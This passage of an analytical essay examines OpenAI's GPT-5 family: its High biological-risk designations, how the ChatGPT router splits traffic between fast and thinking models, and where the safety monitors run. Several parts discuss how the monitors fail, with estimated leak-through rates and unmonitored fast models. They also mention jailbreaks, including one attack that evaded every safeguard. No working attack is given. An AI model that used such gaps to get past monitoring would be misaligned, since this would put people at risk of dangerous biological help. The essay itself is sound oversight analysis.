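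Which model answers matters more if the student next asks how to modify the virus in a laboratory. The router takes complexity into account, so a demanding technical question is more likely to reach gpt-5-thinking and its monitor. But a short, simply worded question can also be dangerous. OpenAI does not say whether the monitor also reads gpt-5-main's earlier answers once a conversation moves to gpt-5-thinking.

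OpenAI considered a related risk, that someone might collect individually harmless pieces of information over several sessions. It judged this risk low because of an experiment with ChatGPT agent. OpenAI says that people with a technical background outside biology took hour-long quizzes on producing two biological agents, one with the agent's help and one without. With help, the average score rose from 44.7 to 50.5 percent on the toxin abrin and fell from 37.8 to 36.9 percent on anthrax. OpenAI had designed the experiment to detect only a large effect, and an hour is much shorter than the weeks or months in its threat model. The participants also used a product in which the monitor covered all traffic, so the results provide little evidence about the risk from a user who moves between gpt-5-thinking and a fast model that may have had no monitor.

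### What the test results show

OpenAI published separate results for the models' training and for the two stages of the monitor.

| Safeguard | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| o3's training | Hard prompts from testers with biology PhDs | 82.9% safe answers |
| gpt-5-thinking's training | The same prompts | 92.1% safe answers |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini's training | The same prompts | 93.6% safe answers |
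| Topical classifier | Text resembling ordinary traffic | 96.0% recall, 73.7% precision |
| Reasoning monitor | Deliberately difficult biology cases | 83.8% recall, 64.7% precision |

Recall is the share of the relevant material that a stage catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. OpenAI favored recall and accepted more false alarms. On the difficult cases, about a third of the reasoning monitor's alarms were false.

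A rough calculation shows how the safeguards might work together. Given 1,000 of the hard prompts, gpt-5-thinking would produce 79 unsafe answers. If the topical classifier recognized 96.0 percent of them as biology and the reasoning monitor caught 83.8 percent of those, the two would stop about 80 percent of the unsafe answers:

0.960 × 0.838 ≈ 0.804

79 × (1 − 0.804) ≈ 15

About 15 of the 1,000 prompts would therefore lead to an unsafe answer that reached the user.

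This is only an illustration, because it assumes that both recall figures apply to these 79 answers and that the two stages make mistakes independently. The stages may well fail on the same answers, for instance when a prompt disguises its subject, but that alone would not change the result much. About 13 unsafe answers would get through if the mistakes overlapped as much as possible, and about 16 if they did not overlap at all.

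The bigger problem is that OpenAI tested the two stages on different material, and neither set matches the hard prompts. The topical classifier's test used a mix of text that resembled normal use, in which most biology is probably easy to recognize. The classifier may miss more when an expert tries to hide the subject. The reasoning monitor's test was much harder. It consisted of borderline cases and of jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards) that had fooled an earlier version, so the monitor might do better on more typical dangerous answers.

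The figure of 15 also does not predict how often real users would get dangerous help. Few people write prompts like these, and gpt-5-thinking gave safe answers to 95.7 percent of a different set of prompts that OpenAI had selected to resemble risky production traffic. A determined attacker could try many times, but each attempt would give OpenAI another chance to detect and ban the account.

Outside testers of gpt-5-thinking often got past the model's training, but OpenAI concluded that its monitor would have stopped nearly all the dangerous answers. One exception was an attack by the UK AI Security Institute that evaded every safeguard, a vulnerability OpenAI was fixing. The other was a possible attack by the research group FAR.AI that greatly reduced the quality of the answers.

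OpenAI published no matching biology figure for gpt-5-main, the fast model. The closest results come from a general jailbreak test, in which gpt-5-main gave safe answers to 93.4 percent of prompts about illicit activity and non-violent crime, and gpt-5-thinking to 99.5 percent. These prompts were not specifically about biology, so the size of the gap between the two models on biology prompts could be quite different.

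If no monitor ran on gpt-5-main, its training would have to prevent unsafe answers on its own. To give only 15 unsafe answers per 1,000 hard biology prompts, the fast model would have to answer 98.5 percent of them safely, a higher rate than gpt-5-thinking achieved through training alone. But a less capable model's unsafe answers may contain more mistakes and be less useful to an attacker. Comparing the two risks would require measuring how often gpt-5-main gives unsafe answers about biology and how much those answers would help a novice.

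## The dispute over separate designations behind one router

OpenAI's High designation and its main biology safeguards applied to particular models, not to ChatGPT as a whole. Neither OpenAI nor its best-known critics seem to have publicly debated whether the designation should have included gpt-5-main, the fast model. Most of the arguments for and against separate designations therefore come from analyzing how GPT-5 works, although some published commentary is relevant.

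### Published commentary

Mowshowitz came closest to addressing the issue in *GPT-5s Are Alive* (August 2025). He described GPT-5 as several models released at once and complained that a user who got a poor answer couldn't know whether the router had picked the wrong one. He also thought OpenAI should run its Preparedness Framework tests only on gpt-5-thinking-pro, the strongest variant, unless a test involved time pressure. That would give the best estimate of the most an attacker could get from GPT-5. But he did not say whether OpenAI should also treat the weaker variants as High if the strongest one was.

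Later critics also focused on the strongest models. In March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro but published a system card only for GPT-5.4 Thinking. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Pro was probably the best model in the world for many tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, including biological research, and that OpenAI seemed to have released it without safety tests. A commenter quoted Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, who had objected when an earlier Pro model came out without a system card. He argued that such documents are called system cards because "the model isn't the only thing" that matters. Brundage was talking about a setting that makes a model stronger, but the same reasoning could apply to a router.

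In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons, starting in the summer of 2025. Pearl (2026) writes in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* that biology and terrorism experts judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions were about poisons. It banned the users but did not notify the authorities. OpenAI says it notifies them when a threat is credible. Pearl refers only to "ChatGPT", so his account does not show whether a fast model or a thinking model gave the answers.

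Another of the Journal's findings is ambiguous in the same way. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating in the fall of 2025. "GPT-5" could mean the thinking model or the whole family, and a change to one would not necessarily affect the other.

### The case for separate designations

The main argument for separate designations is that the High threshold concerns what a model can do. If gpt-5-main can't give a novice High-level help, sending it more messages through the router doesn't change that. Any such help in ChatGPT would have to come from a thinking model. By the same logic, GPT-4o did not become more dangerous when OpenAI put it back in the same menu as gpt-5-thinking.

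This argument is sound if gpt-5-main was below the threshold and its answers don't become much more useful when a stronger model has contributed to the conversation. OpenAI published no evidence on either condition.

A second argument is that the safeguards apply whenever a thinking model answers. If the router switches to gpt-5-thinking halfway through a conversation, the monitor checks that model's answers as it would if the user had selected it. A router that sends too many messages to the thinking model therefore creates no gap in the monitoring.

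However, this does not protect answers from gpt-5-main, which may have had to rely on its training alone. Some signs suggested that this training was less robust. OpenAI reported regressions in how well gpt-5-main followed the instruction hierarchy, which ranks OpenAI's instructions above a developer's and a developer's above a user's, and promised a fix. In all the biology red-teaming that OpenAI described, outside experts tried to get dangerous answers from gpt-5-thinking, with o3 as a comparison in some campaigns.

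A much later case shows why a second layer of safeguards can matter. SecureBio tested versions of one OpenAI model with different safeguards and reported the results in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). An early version without the biology classifiers rarely refused requests about evading DNA screening, while every version with the full production safeguards refused them. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused even without the classifiers. A similar weakness in a fast model's training would be serious if the model had dangerous capabilities and no monitor.

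The remaining argument is that monitoring gpt-5-main, which answered most messages in ChatGPT, would greatly increase the number of harmless conversations that OpenAI checked. In areas where experts disagree about what to restrict, OpenAI considered excessive refusals more likely than leaks of dangerous information.

A calculation with partly invented numbers shows how the costs might add up. Suppose gpt-5-main receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 10,000 are about biology. If the topical classifier performs as it did in OpenAI's tests, it recognizes 96.0 percent of those 10,000, and 73.7 percent of the messages it flags are really about biology:

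10,000 × 0.960 = 9,600

9,600 ÷ 0.737 ≈ 13,000

The reasoning monitor, which is slower and uses more computing power, would then check about 13,000 messages, or 1.3 percent of the total. The extra computation would probably be manageable.

Wrongly blocked answers could be a bigger problem. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 biology messages would lead to a dangerous answer, and the reasoning monitor wrongly blocks 1 percent of the harmless answers it checks. With the 83.8 percent recall from OpenAI's tests, the monitor would block about 8 dangerous answers and about 96 harmless ones. More than nine in ten blocked answers would be harmless, compared with one in three in OpenAI's tests, because OpenAI used deliberately difficult cases and dangerous requests are rare in everyday use.

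According to The Decoder, OpenAI executives told staff that the models shouldn't refuse requests too often because that could block health researchers. The concern was about refusals in general, and there is no evidence that it determined which models OpenAI designated High.

The argument about the safeguards' drawbacks is also weaker against monitoring than against blocking, because OpenAI could scan the fast model's conversations for dangerous users without withholding answers. It could reserve blocking for the most serious cases. It could do this without designating the model as High, since it had already applied the biology safeguards to gpt-5-thinking-mini without stating a designation for it.

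### The case for designating the whole product

The simplest argument for a single designation is that ChatGPT users see a single GPT-5. OpenAI called GPT-5 a "unified system", and someone who asks a biology question gets an answer from whichever model the router picks. Willison wrote in *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* that the arrangement in GPT-5.1, the next version, felt "more confusing than the GPT-5 routing situation".

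Users' confusion about which model is answering matters more for accountability than for safety. If a researcher or journalist finds a dangerous answer in ChatGPT, they may be unable to tell whether a High model's safeguards failed or the answer came from a model that OpenAI had never designated High. The confusion doesn't make the answer more dangerous, because OpenAI knows which model it used and can apply the right safeguards even if the user doesn't know.

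Another argument is that the router keeps changing because OpenAI trains it on live data. Mowshowitz expected the company to favor models that use less computing power. The share of biology questions that reach gpt-5-main could therefore grow after release without a new safety assessment.

A change in how the router divides questions would matter only if OpenAI had misjudged gpt-5-main. If the fast model is below the threshold, sending it more questions reduces the High-level help available. If the router instead sends more questions to gpt-5-thinking, the monitor checks more answers. An update to gpt-5-main itself is more serious because it can change the model's capabilities, so earlier findings about it might no longer hold.

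OpenAI could also use the router as a safeguard. Mowshowitz noticed that gpt-5-thinking did very well on OpenAI's self-harm tests and suggested routing anything related to self-harm to it. OpenAI could likewise send borderline biology questions to a thinking model with a monitor. To recognize those questions, it would have to run at least a quick classifier on messages that would otherwise go to the fast model. The models could keep separate designations, but the router would take danger into account when choosing between them.

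There are two stronger arguments for a single designation. The first is that OpenAI designated gpt-5-thinking High as a precaution, because it was unsure whether the model reached the threshold, so it arguably needed to show that the other models were a safe distance below it. The second is that a conversation can pass between models, so one model can build on another's work.

Whether these arguments succeed depends on three separate questions: whether gpt-5-main was below the High threshold, whether several models together can do more than the best one alone, and whether a designation should apply to a model, a setting or a product. Someone could be confident that gpt-5-main was below High and still want OpenAI to monitor all of ChatGPT, for example, because of what the models might do together.

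### Was the fast model below the threshold?

A defender of OpenAI could argue that gpt-5-main was weaker than o3, and that o3 was below High. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), which OpenAI researchers published in the same month as the GPT-5 release, described o3 as below the High level for biological risk. OpenAI published no equivalent statement about gpt-5-main.

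The first part has some support, since gpt-5-main scored lower than o3 on HealthBench Hard and on SimpleQA (46 percent versus 54 percent), but neither test is about biological weapons.

But OpenAI also treated gpt-5-thinking as High, although its biology scores were about the same as o3's. If those scores justified precaution in August, o3's level was no longer clearly safe. gpt-5-main would then have to be weaker than o3 by a large enough margin to allow for OpenAI's uncertainty about where the threshold lies.

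One way to express this is with a test score, *s*, an allowance for abilities the test may have missed, *e*, and the lowest score at which a model might plausibly be High, *L*. A model is safely below the threshold if:

*s* + *e* < *L*

Suppose OpenAI thinks that the threshold lies somewhere between 40 and 60 points on a test, and that better techniques could add 5 points to a model's score. A thinking model that scores 50 could be on either side of the threshold, which is a reason for precaution. A fast model that scores 30 is safely below it, because better techniques would raise its score only to 35. But a fast model that scores 38 could reach 43, which might be above the threshold, even though it starts 12 points behind the thinking model.

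These numbers are invented, and a real decision would combine several tests with expert judgment. OpenAI published neither a biology score for gpt-5-main nor a lowest plausible threshold, so outsiders can't make the comparison.

In its *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025), METR, an outside nonprofit that assesses catastrophic risks from AI, tried to infer where OpenAI's threshold for High was. The review covered OpenAI's plans for testing gpt-oss, its downloadable models. METR noted that o3 was close to High and had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. It therefore thought the fourth, ProtocolQA, might be especially important in deciding whether a model was High.

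But gpt-5-thinking also scored below the experts on ProtocolQA, the most obvious remaining marker of High capability, and OpenAI still designated it High in August. A low score on that test would therefore not have shown that gpt-5-main was safely below the threshold.

Demanding a margin can go too far. If every model near a High model also counts as possibly High, the same argument could be repeated for slightly weaker models until the designation covered models that nobody considers dangerous. A stated margin would prevent this by setting a level below which the precaution no longer applied. OpenAI would have to explain why it thought a model was far enough below the threshold, but not prove that the model was harmless.

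OpenAI could reply that the designation was mainly preparation for future updates and implied nothing about gpt-5-main. This is a fair defense of starting with one model, but it doesn't explain how OpenAI knew that the fast model didn't need the same safeguards.

gpt-5-main was probably below the High threshold, since it scored lower than o3 on the available general tests and even o3 was not clearly High. The evidence does not show how far below the threshold it was.

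### Can models do more together than the best one alone?

GPT-5's router sends each message to one model and does not merge the models' answers. If each message were a separate task, the fast model would make answers quicker and cheaper, but ChatGPT could still do no better on any task than its best model.

Combining several attempts can raise that limit, so OpenAI also ran its biology tests on gpt-5-thinking-pro. Tools can raise it too, as they had for ChatGPT agent.

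SimpleQA provides a harmless illustration with two different models. gpt-5-thinking answered 55 percent of the questions correctly and gpt-5-main 46 percent. If they made mistakes independently, at least one of them would be right on about 76 percent:

1 − (0.45 × 0.54) ≈ 0.76

In practice the gain would be smaller, because similar models tend to fail on the same questions. More importantly, someone has to recognize the correct answer when the models disagree. Experts can often do this, but the High threshold concerns novices, who may not be able to. Access to two models is therefore less useful to a novice than one would expect from the 76 percent.

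Within a conversation, one model can also build on what another wrote earlier. If gpt-5-thinking gives a careful explanation and gpt-5-main answers the next message, gpt-5-main starts with material it might not have produced itself. Its answer could then be better than anything it would write in a new conversation, and a test of gpt-5-main alone would miss that improvement.

A fast model that is below the threshold when tested alone might be closer to it in a conversation where gpt-5-thinking wrote earlier replies, which is another reason to want a margin below the threshold. The pair isn't necessarily stronger than gpt-5-thinking alone, which could have answered the next message too. The risk is also reduced because the monitor has already checked the thinking model's text.

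Two models used together are most likely to outperform the better one when each is good at something the other is not. On the published tests, gpt-5-thinking beat gpt-5-main on both factual questions and difficult health conversations, so the fast model seemed to have little to add. gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking-mini look more complementary, because gpt-5-main did much better on the factual questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini did better on the health conversations. That pair might do more together than either model alone, but gpt-5-thinking scored higher than both on each test, so the pair would not necessarily outperform it.

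According to OpenAI's current guide to reasoning models, the three GPT-5.6 models can reuse one another's hidden reasoning from earlier in a conversation, but models from different families cannot. By default, OpenAI's API gave earlier models only the messages from previous turns. The case for testing a family of models together gets stronger as the models pass more work to one another.

OpenAI could test directly whether switching between models adds capability by giving the same biology tasks to a helpful-only gpt-5-thinking and to a version of ChatGPT that switches between helpful-only models. If the mixed system did no better, OpenAI could treat the product's capability as that of its best model. If it did better, the product would need its own assessment in addition to tests of the individual models.

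OpenAI had outside testers attack the finished product within ChatGPT, but it described that work as testing safeguards. It published no comparison showing whether the GPT-5 models could do more together than the best of them could alone, so that remains an open question. The scores give little reason to expect a large effect in August 2025.

### Should a designation follow the weights, the effort setting or the product?

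A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they largely determine what it can do. OpenAI could apply a designation to a set of weights wherever and however it runs them, to a model only when that model reasons at length, or to every model in a product.

OpenAI's *GPT-5*, a reference page for developers, lists all four of the API's effort levels, from minimal to high, under a single model, which had one dated version at launch. A developer who selects minimal effort therefore gets a quick answer from gpt-5-thinking, which OpenAI designated as High for biology.

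The fast model is available separately in the API as gpt-5-chat-latest. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Chat* lists a limit of 128,000 tokens, or pieces of text, per conversation, compared with 400,000 for gpt-5. Both models have a knowledge cutoff of September 30, 2024, so they may have a lot in common, but OpenAI has not said whether it built them from the same underlying model.

OpenAI designated gpt-5-thinking as High and promised to monitor all of its traffic, with no exception for minimal reasoning effort. A developer could send the same simple question to gpt-5 at minimal effort and to gpt-5-chat-latest and get two quick answers of similar quality. OpenAI committed to monitoring the gpt-5 traffic for biological risk but did not mention gpt-5-chat-latest.

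The three possible rules would treat the main cases differently:

| Case | Designation by weights | Designation by effort | Designation by product | OpenAI in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking at high effort | High | High | High | High |
| gpt-5-thinking at minimal effort | High | Possibly not High | High | High |
| gpt-5-thinking-pro | High | High | High | High |
| gpt-5-main in ChatGPT | Needs its own finding | Probably not High | High | Not stated |
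| gpt-5-main in the API | Needs its own finding | Probably not High | Depends on how OpenAI defines the product | Not stated |

OpenAI's decisions are most consistent with designating models by their weights. That choice is reasonable even if an answer at minimal effort is no more dangerous than one from a fast model, because a developer can raise the effort with the next request, and a thief who stole the weights could run them at any setting. The Preparedness Framework also calls for testing a model at its most capable. OpenAI's later *GPT-5.6 August Update* describes a similar practice, in which the company assesses capabilities at maximum effort but safe behavior at the lowest settings it deploys.

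Effort is also a poor dividing line because its effect depends on the task. When it launched GPT-5, OpenAI wrote that raising effort above the low setting improved scores little on simple searches through long documents but by several percentage points on a visual reasoning test. Minimal effort might lower scores only slightly on biology questions that mainly require recall, but a lot on questions that require diagnosing a failed experiment. OpenAI did not publish biology scores for gpt-5-thinking at different effort settings, so the size of any drop is unknown.

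A rule based on reasoning effort would require separate tests at each setting, and the number of settings has grown. OpenAI's current guide lists seven, from none to max, though not every model supports all of them. Models also adjust how much they reason within a setting, so the same setting can produce a quick reply to an easy task and a long chain of reasoning for a hard one.

GPT-5.1 made the distinction between fast and thinking models even less clear. According to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, a reference page for developers, gpt-5.1 does no reasoning by default, whereas earlier models defaulted to medium effort and did not let developers turn reasoning off entirely. Developers could therefore use GPT-5.1 as either a fast or a thinking model. By contrast, OpenAI's guide states that GPT-6.2 Astra, one of its newest models, rejects requests to turn reasoning off.

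The low-effort case weakens one defense of the August split, which is that OpenAI needed safeguards only on answers that gave High-level help. By that reasoning, OpenAI could have left minimal-effort answers unmonitored and switched the monitor on whenever a developer raised the effort, but it monitored the whole model. It seems to have judged that a simple rule with some unnecessary checks was safer than trying to identify every setting at which the model might be dangerous.

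That reasoning does not automatically extend to gpt-5-main. Raising the reasoning effort on gpt-5 produces a more capable answer from the same weights, whereas ChatGPT switches from gpt-5-main to a different model, gpt-5-thinking, which has its own designation and monitor. OpenAI can consistently apply the High designation to every setting of one model and still assess another model separately.

Designating the whole product as High would cover the fast model in ChatGPT, but it would create a new inconsistency in the API, where developers choose a model directly instead of going through a router. The same gpt-5-main weights could be High in ChatGPT but not in the API. OpenAI could avoid this by designating every model in the GPT-5 release, but that would also include the much weaker gpt-5-thinking-nano.

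Weights are therefore the most workable basis for deciding which models are High, while the product is a better basis for deciding where monitors should run and whether models are more capable together. For this to work, OpenAI would have to state a finding for every set of weights it releases. Otherwise a model could go without High safeguards because nobody had assessed it.

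## September 2025 to March 2026: fast models begin to reason

When OpenAI released GPT-5, its router did not choose models based on how sensitive or dangerous a message was. OpenAI began to change that within weeks because of concerns about users in emotional distress, not about biology. By the end of 2025 it had also given its fast model some ability to reason and removed the router from free accounts. Both changes weakened the reasons for treating fast and thinking models differently. But the only models OpenAI clearly designated High in biology during these months either always reasoned or were built for long coding tasks.

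### Routing as a safeguard

On September 2, 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those in which its system detected signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like gpt-5-thinking, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI said that in its tests, reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

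By the end of the month OpenAI was testing the system, and users of GPT-4o had noticed. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote in response that the switch applied to individual messages and was temporary, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Reasoning models had this role only briefly. On October 3 OpenAI updated the fast model, which it now called GPT-5 Instant. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the new version handled distress as well as GPT-5 Thinking did. If a user had selected Auto or a non-reasoning model, the router now sent these conversations to GPT-5 Instant, which answered faster.

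OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the October version with the August 15 version on deliberately difficult conversations. The share of acceptable answers rose from 27.3 to 92.6 percent when users showed signs of psychosis, mania or delusions, and from 50.7 to 97.6 percent when they seemed emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. On requests for help with non-violent illicit activity, it rose from 72 to 80 percent. Accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 46 to 44 percent. The update seems to have affected the model's behavior much more than its factual knowledge.

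OpenAI published neither biology results nor a Preparedness Framework decision for the update, possibly because it saw no plausible chance that the update would cross a threshold.

The distress system showed that OpenAI could route messages by subject and override a user's choice of model, so it could have sent biology questions to gpt-5-thinking and its monitor. That would have put someone trying to make a weapon under better monitoring but also given them a more capable model, a tradeoff that didn't arise for users in crisis, for whom the reasoning model was safer.

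Suppose the fast model had no monitor and gave unsafe answers to 150 of 1,000 hard biology prompts, an invented number. Based on OpenAI's test results, gpt-5-thinking and its monitor might let through about 15. Routing all 1,000 prompts to gpt-5-thinking would reduce the total harm unless its unsafe answers were more than ten times as harmful as the fast model's. They could be, if the fast model's answers contained too many mistakes to be useful. Running the monitor on the fast model would avoid this tradeoff.

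When the system flags a harmless question by mistake, routing the user to another model has an advantage over having the monitor block the answer, because the user still gets a reply. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that only about 0.01 percent of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It compared the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Dangerous biology questions are presumably rare too, so the system could flag more harmless questions than dangerous ones.

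### GPT-5.1 Instant decides when to think

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on November 12, 2025. In the system card addendum, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.1 Instant had an "adaptive reasoning capability" that let it decide when to think before responding. The release notes describe this as light reasoning for tougher questions. A router called GPT-5.1 Auto still chose whether Instant or GPT-5.1 Thinking would answer a message. If it chose Instant, that model now decided whether to reason first.

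GPT-5.1 Instant could do some reasoning itself, and difficult laboratory questions were among the most likely to trigger it. This matters for biology because OpenAI had promised to monitor gpt-5-thinking, which did the reasoning in August, but had never clearly said that it monitored the fast model.

The change also weakened the best argument for leaving out the fast model, which was that it didn't reason and so was clearly less capable than the thinking model, which was itself only near the High threshold. Light reasoning may have added little to its biology capabilities, but OpenAI published no biology test results for GPT-5.1 Instant, so we don't know how much it added.

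Meanwhile, thinking models were getting faster. In September, OpenAI let paying users choose how long GPT-5 Thinking reasoned, and gave Pro subscribers a "Light" setting for the quickest replies. In early 2026, it shortened GPT-5.2 Thinking's standard thinking time twice, the first time because users preferred faster answers. It also accidentally shortened the "Extended" setting on January 10 and fixed the mistake on February 4.

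None of these adjustments changed the thinking models' designation, which makes sense if High applies to a model's weights and not to how long it reasons. By the same rule, OpenAI could not determine GPT-5.1 Instant's status from how quickly it usually answered, and needed to make a separate finding for it.

### Did "GPT-5.1" include the fast model?

OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5.1 addendum that it was "continuing to treat GPT-5.1 as High risk" in biology and chemistry, as it had done for GPT-5 at launch, and to apply the corresponding safeguards. It did not mention Instant or Thinking in that sentence, but the addendum is about both models, so the statement, read literally, covers both.

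In May 2026, however, OpenAI called GPT-5.5 Instant the first Instant model it was treating as High. Both statements can be true only if "GPT-5.1" meant GPT-5.1 Thinking.

That is probably what OpenAI meant. The comparison with GPT-5's launch refers to a decision that named only gpt-5-thinking. A month later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) described the company's earlier designations as applying to "gpt-5.1-thinking and gpt-5-thinking". However, in the next sentence of the November addendum, OpenAI reported that "GPT-5.1 models", in the plural, had no plausible chance of reaching High in cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. It could have said the same about GPT-5.1 Instant in biology, but it did not.

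Even if OpenAI never designated GPT-5.1 Instant as High, it may have applied the biology safeguards to the model, as it had with gpt-5-thinking-mini in August. The May 2026 card is slight evidence that it didn't, because OpenAI wrote there that it had applied biological safeguards to GPT-5.5 Instant as a result of the designation. But that doesn't rule out earlier, partial protection. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI monitored GPT-5.1 Instant's answers about biology before removing the model from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026.

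### GPT-5.2 and the effect of refusals

OpenAI was more specific about GPT-5.2, which it released on December 11, 2025. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it was treating gpt-5.2-thinking as High in biology and had applied the safeguards "for this model". Later in the card, it used looser wording again, treating "this launch" as High and describing "these models" as still on the cusp of being able to help a novice.

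OpenAI listed four biology tests, having dropped the long-form questions about the stages of an attack that it had used in August. The written findings name only thinking models:

| Test | OpenAI's finding for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | All models above the median expert's 22.1% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | All models below the median expert's 42% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | No model above the expert consensus of 80%; gpt-5.2-thinking below earlier models because it refused more often |
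| TroubleshootingBench | gpt-5.2-thinking highest, three points above gpt-5.1-thinking |

The tacit knowledge result shows how safety training can hide a model's knowledge. With every refusal counted as correct, gpt-5.2-thinking scored 83.33 percent, above the expert consensus, which no model in the published comparison had reached. This is an upper limit, because the model would probably have got some of the refused questions wrong. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company uses this method internally when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold.

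In the same card, OpenAI reported that gpt-5.2-thinking refused, or only partly answered, 30 percent of these questions. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's report that every model beat the 63 percent scored by an expert at the 80th percentile, because subtracting 30 points from 83.33 leaves about 53 percent. OpenAI may have marked some of the partial answers as correct, or the 30 percent figure may come from a different run of the test.

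GPT-5.2 Instant does not appear in the written biology findings. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, it did worse than GPT-5.1 Instant but better than the October version of GPT-5 Instant. OpenAI blamed some of the errors on its automated grader, but the rest seemed to be a real decline in how the model handled some requests about illicit activity. OpenAI's policy on illicit activity includes biological risks, so a decline there would be more worrying if the fast model had no monitor.

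### A High coding model and an unlabeled chat model

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for long programming tasks. OpenAI wrote that it was treating the model as High in biology, "like other recent models", and applying the same safeguards as for its other models "that reach this designation". The second phrase implies that some models did not reach it, so the first does not necessarily mean that all recent models, including the Instant ones, were High.

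OpenAI designated the coding model High in biology even though it did not intend the model for conversation. It reported that the model scored about the same as GPT-5.2 Thinking on TroubleshootingBench. The designation therefore didn't depend on how likely people were to use the model for biology. If it had, there would have been a stronger case for designating ChatGPT's default model, which answered far more everyday questions.

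GPT-5.3-Codex was also the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Eight weeks earlier, OpenAI had written that the GPT-5.2 models had no plausible chance of reaching that level. GPT-5.3-Codex then passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, and the company could no longer rule out High capability. The December finding may have been right about the GPT-5.2 models, but it was a weak basis for assumptions about the next release, and the same is true of findings about fast models in biology.

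OpenAI nevertheless released its next fast model, GPT-5.3 Instant, without stating the model's status in biology. The *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), dated March 2, has no section on the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote only that its approach to safety was "largely the same" as for GPT-5.2 Instant, whose status in biology it had not stated either.

OpenAI may have judged that the framework did not require a new assessment of GPT-5.3 Instant, or it may have carried one out without publishing it.

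In August 2025, a reader could at least compare the fast model with a thinking model that OpenAI had tested for the same release. OpenAI never made a GPT-5.3 Thinking, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), so the closest models to compare with GPT-5.3 Instant were GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.3-Codex.

The public scores show no sign that the Instant models were becoming much more capable. In May 2026, OpenAI published results for all three on the same versions of its tests:

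| Fast model | HealthBench Hard, adjusted for answer length | Safe answers on non-violent illicit behavior | Safe answers on violent illicit behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 21.6 | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 23.3 | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 20.2 | 92.7% | 92.5% |

GPT-5.3 Instant had the lowest score of the three on difficult health conversations. This is some evidence that it was no closer to the High threshold than its predecessors, although health advice is a poor substitute for a biology test. The safety scores, which OpenAI measured without any outside monitor, rose with GPT-5.2 Instant and then fell with GPT-5.3 Instant.

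The strongest models had a similar gap in their documentation. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* argues that OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro without separate safety tests for either, and that Pro models have lacked their own system cards since at least o3-pro. The concern with Pro models is that extra computing power could make them more capable than the thinking version OpenAI had measured, while the concern with Instant models is that OpenAI may have relied on their being weaker without publishing a measurement.

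### OpenAI withdraws the router from free accounts

On the day it released GPT-5.2, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users on free accounts and Go, its cheapest subscription, to a thinking model. According to OpenAI's release notes, these users would get GPT-5.2 Instant by default and could select Thinking from a menu. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* put the number of people affected in the hundreds of millions.

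OpenAI said it made the change "to maximize choice". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* describes it as a way to save money, since many people would never change the default. Neither explanation concerns biological risk. Gizmodo also connects the change with the end of routing sensitive messages to reasoning models, but OpenAI's release notes date that decision to October 3.

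Most paying users kept the router. On March 17, 2026, OpenAI turned Auto into a setting called "Auto-switch to Thinking", which these users could turn on or off. The next day it made GPT-5.4 mini the model behind the "Thinking" option for free and Go users. Other paying users who selected Thinking got the full GPT-5.4 Thinking until they reached a usage limit.

For free users, these changes removed one objection to separate designations. A user who had not selected Thinking now knew a fast model would answer, which also made it easier to trace a dangerous answer to the model that produced it.

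But the changes also made the fast model's status more important. In August, the router might have sent a free user's complicated biology question to gpt-5-thinking, whose answers OpenAI had promised to monitor. From December, the question stayed with Instant unless the user chose otherwise. This added to the risk only if Instant had no monitor and was not safely below the High threshold. OpenAI had published nothing that settled either point.

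On October 22, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 Instant the model for people using ChatGPT without an account. These users had no accounts for OpenAI to ban, so its safeguards for them depended more heavily on the model's training and on any monitor that could block an individual answer.

### An outside test of ChatGPT 5.2 Auto

An independent test of the fast and thinking models could have filled some of these gaps. Richter's *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) compared "ChatGPT 5.2 Auto" with Gemini 3 Pro Thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 and Meta's Muse Spark Thinking. Auto could send a question to either Instant or Thinking, but Richter reported its results as those of a single system.

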